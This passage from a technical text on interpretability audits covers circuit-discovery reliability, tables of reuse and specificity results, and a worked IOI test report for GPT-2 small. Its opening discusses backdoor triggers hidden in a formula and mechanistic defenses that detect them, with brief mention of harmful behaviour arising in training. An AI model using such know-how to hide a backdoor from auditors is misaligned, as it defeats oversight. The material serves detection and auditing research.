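Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They also describe a case where examining the parts individually fails. Two logical formulas differ on only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of its own input values at least one time in eight. So no gate does anything unusual on the trigger, and only the gates' combination produces the different answer. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise, much as changing the units can reveal a mechanism in a neural network.

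The theory does not transfer directly to harmful behavior that arises during training. Nobody draws the trigger for such behavior at random, and relearning the model by a similar process could reproduce the behavior instead of removing it. But a developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

### Checking that a set is stable and specific

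A group of components can pass a removal test because it suits the chosen prompts, or because the model needs it for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, developed a procedure that addresses both problems and applied it to five models and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, rank the components by attribution and keep the top 10%.
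2. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these lists. Reuse is the average share of each list that belongs to the circuit.
3. Set the circuit's components to zero and measure the fall in accuracy on 200 new examples. Compare it with the fall after removing a random set with the same number of each type of component.
4. Remove the circuits of the other five tasks, one at a time. The specificity gap is the fall caused by removing the task's own circuit minus the average fall caused by removing the others.

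They used two gradient-based attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were stable across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Removing neurons affected tasks much more selectively, but few neurons recurred across examples.

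A circuit can also be stable because of the attribution method used to find it. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 (0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets), while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. A tester should therefore repeat the search with another method as well as other prompts.

The specificity gap may be small even if each circuit is specific to its task. If removing any of the circuits breaks the model badly enough, accuracy on every task falls to its minimum and the gap disappears. Removing a smaller group of components, or scoring the logit margin instead of accuracy, would make a real difference easier to see.

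Low reuse is also ambiguous, because if several neurons are copies, attribution may pick a different copy on each example. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that a discovery method can return circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. Testing each set of neurons on the prompts that produced the other set helps distinguish interchangeable sets from unreliable ones.

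Comparison with random sets is just as important when a tester keeps a circuit and removes everything else. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), an initial set of named heads did no better in this test than a random set of the same size or no heads at all. After the researchers added heads from further searches, a set of 79 preserved about 60% of the model's margin.

Some of the prompts should differ from those used in the search, because a mechanism can seem unnecessary on ordinary prompts and still control what the model does on unusual ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced a model's attention with uniform attention. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar data changed substantially, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

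Fixing the analysis in advance also matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the search objective, replacement value, score, threshold and other defensible choices in a preregistered study of IOI in GPT-2 small. The resulting claims about the circuit had a flip rate of 0.73. One threshold rule yielded no acceptable circuit in 52.3% of the analyses to which it applied. Someone who tried many combinations of these choices and reported only one could have supported very different conclusions.

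### A worked test report

Erramilli's experiments on IOI in GPT-2 small provide most of the information required for a test report. The entries below treat each group of heads as one unit and add two controls from Gong and colleagues. The thresholds e and t are illustrative, and an auditor would have to set them before seeing any results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and behavior | GPT-2 small choosing the right name in IOI sentences |
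| Score | Logit margin between the two names |
| Units | Three name movers; eight backups; two negative name movers |
| Prompts | 128 pairs of names in four sentence frames, each with the names in both orders |
| Replacement values | Each head's average output for the template; zero |
| Thresholds | Inert below e = 0.5; joint effect above t = 1 |
| Removals | 21 combinations, including each group alone and pairs of groups |
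| Result on the original template, using averages | Name movers 0.46; backups 0.35; both groups 1.87 |
| Average excess for name movers and backups, all sentence types | 1.08 using averages; 1.27 using zeros (95% interval 1.01 to 1.56) |
| Prediction of new removals on one template | Separate group effects explain 75% of the variation; adding interactions between groups explains 91% |
| Random control | Random sets of eleven heads had roughly additive effects in Gong and colleagues' experiment with zeros |
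| Effect on unrelated text | Removing the name movers and backups gave a KL divergence of 0.09, against 0.24 for the name movers and random heads |
| Not covered | The other 131 heads, the MLP layers, restoration tests, other kinds of prompt, and detection rates on planted mechanisms |

These results indicate that the name movers and the backups interact. On the original template, with average outputs as replacements, removing either group alone lowers the margin by less than 0.5, while removing both lowers it by 1.87. If the groups acted independently, removing both would lower it by less than 1. The joint effect also exceeds the sum of the separate effects on average across the other sentence types, with both replacement values.

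The results do not show that every head in the two groups is individually inert, because the units are whole groups. They also do not show that every large interaction is a backup. The name movers interact even more strongly with the negative name movers (1.83 using averages), but the negative name movers lower the margin in the intact model, so they are not spare copies.

A negative claim needs equally careful wording. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit from each of four models and searched the remaining connections again with EAP-IG, but found no compact replacement that reproduced much of the behavior. The paper limits its conclusion to that search method and score, and notes that finding a backup might require a different objective, different data or a much larger set of connections. Suppose a tester removes 300 random pairs drawn from the 131 heads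 outside the three groups in GPT-2 small, and finds no effect above t. The tester could write, "With 95% confidence, at most about 1% of these pairs lower the IOI margin by more than 1 on these prompts, with these replacement values." There are 8,515 such pairs, so up to about 85 could still have an effect that large.
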